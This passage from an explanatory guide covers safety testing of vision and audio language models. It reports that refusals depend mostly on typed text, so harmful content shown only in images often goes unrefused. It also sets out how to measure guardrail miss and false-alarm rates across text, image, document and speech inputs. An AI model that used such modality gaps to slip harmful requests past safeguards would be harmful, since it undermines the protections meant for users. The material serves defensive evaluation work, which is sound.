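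Refusals are less consistent when the typed text is harmless but the picture is harmful. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models and found that refusals depended mainly on the typed words, while harmful pictures alone rarely led to a refusal. Adding a picture to a harmful typed request could make a refusal more or less likely. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of such requests without a picture and 76.9% with a harmful one. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% without a picture and 88–99% with any picture, even a blank one.

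Training therefore needs examples in which the harm appears only in the picture or recording, along with harmless examples in the same formats so that the model doesn't learn to refuse pictures in general. Gou and colleagues made some of this data inexpensively by using ECSO to write safe answers to the questions in VLGuard, a safety training set of 3,000 examples. LLaVA became safer after training on these answers than after training on the original, human-checked ones.

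Audio models also vary in how they respond to spoken and written prompts. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to spoken prompts and Qwen2 to written ones, though the differences were small.

### Test the same content in every format

A company can find the gaps in a deployed system by sending the same content as typed text, an image, a document and speech, then measuring the miss rate and false-alarm rate for each format. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of typed requests and pictures is a good example to follow, because only the format changed and the test included harmless requests.

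For each test file, the company should save the extractor's output, the guardrail's verdict and the model's answer with the guardrail off. Together, these show whether the classifier or the extractor needs work.

*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) avoids counting unread files as safe answers by first judging whether the model understood the input, then calculating

harmful answers to understood inputs / all understood inputs

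A company should also report how many inputs the model didn't understand.

*Omni-SafetyBench* also checked its synthetic speech with a speech recogniser. At first, 98.4% of the recordings matched the script, and all did after corrections. This check is sensible when testing a model, but it would spoil a test of a transcript filter because it removes the recordings that the recogniser gets wrong. A filter test should keep any recording that a person can understand and include speech in noisy rooms, whispers, dialects, messy handwriting and long PDFs.

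Measuring a false-alarm rate takes far more test files than measuring a miss rate. If a guardrail flags none of 300 harmless files, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms on a million uploads. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless files with no false alarms, and the company needs that many in each format.
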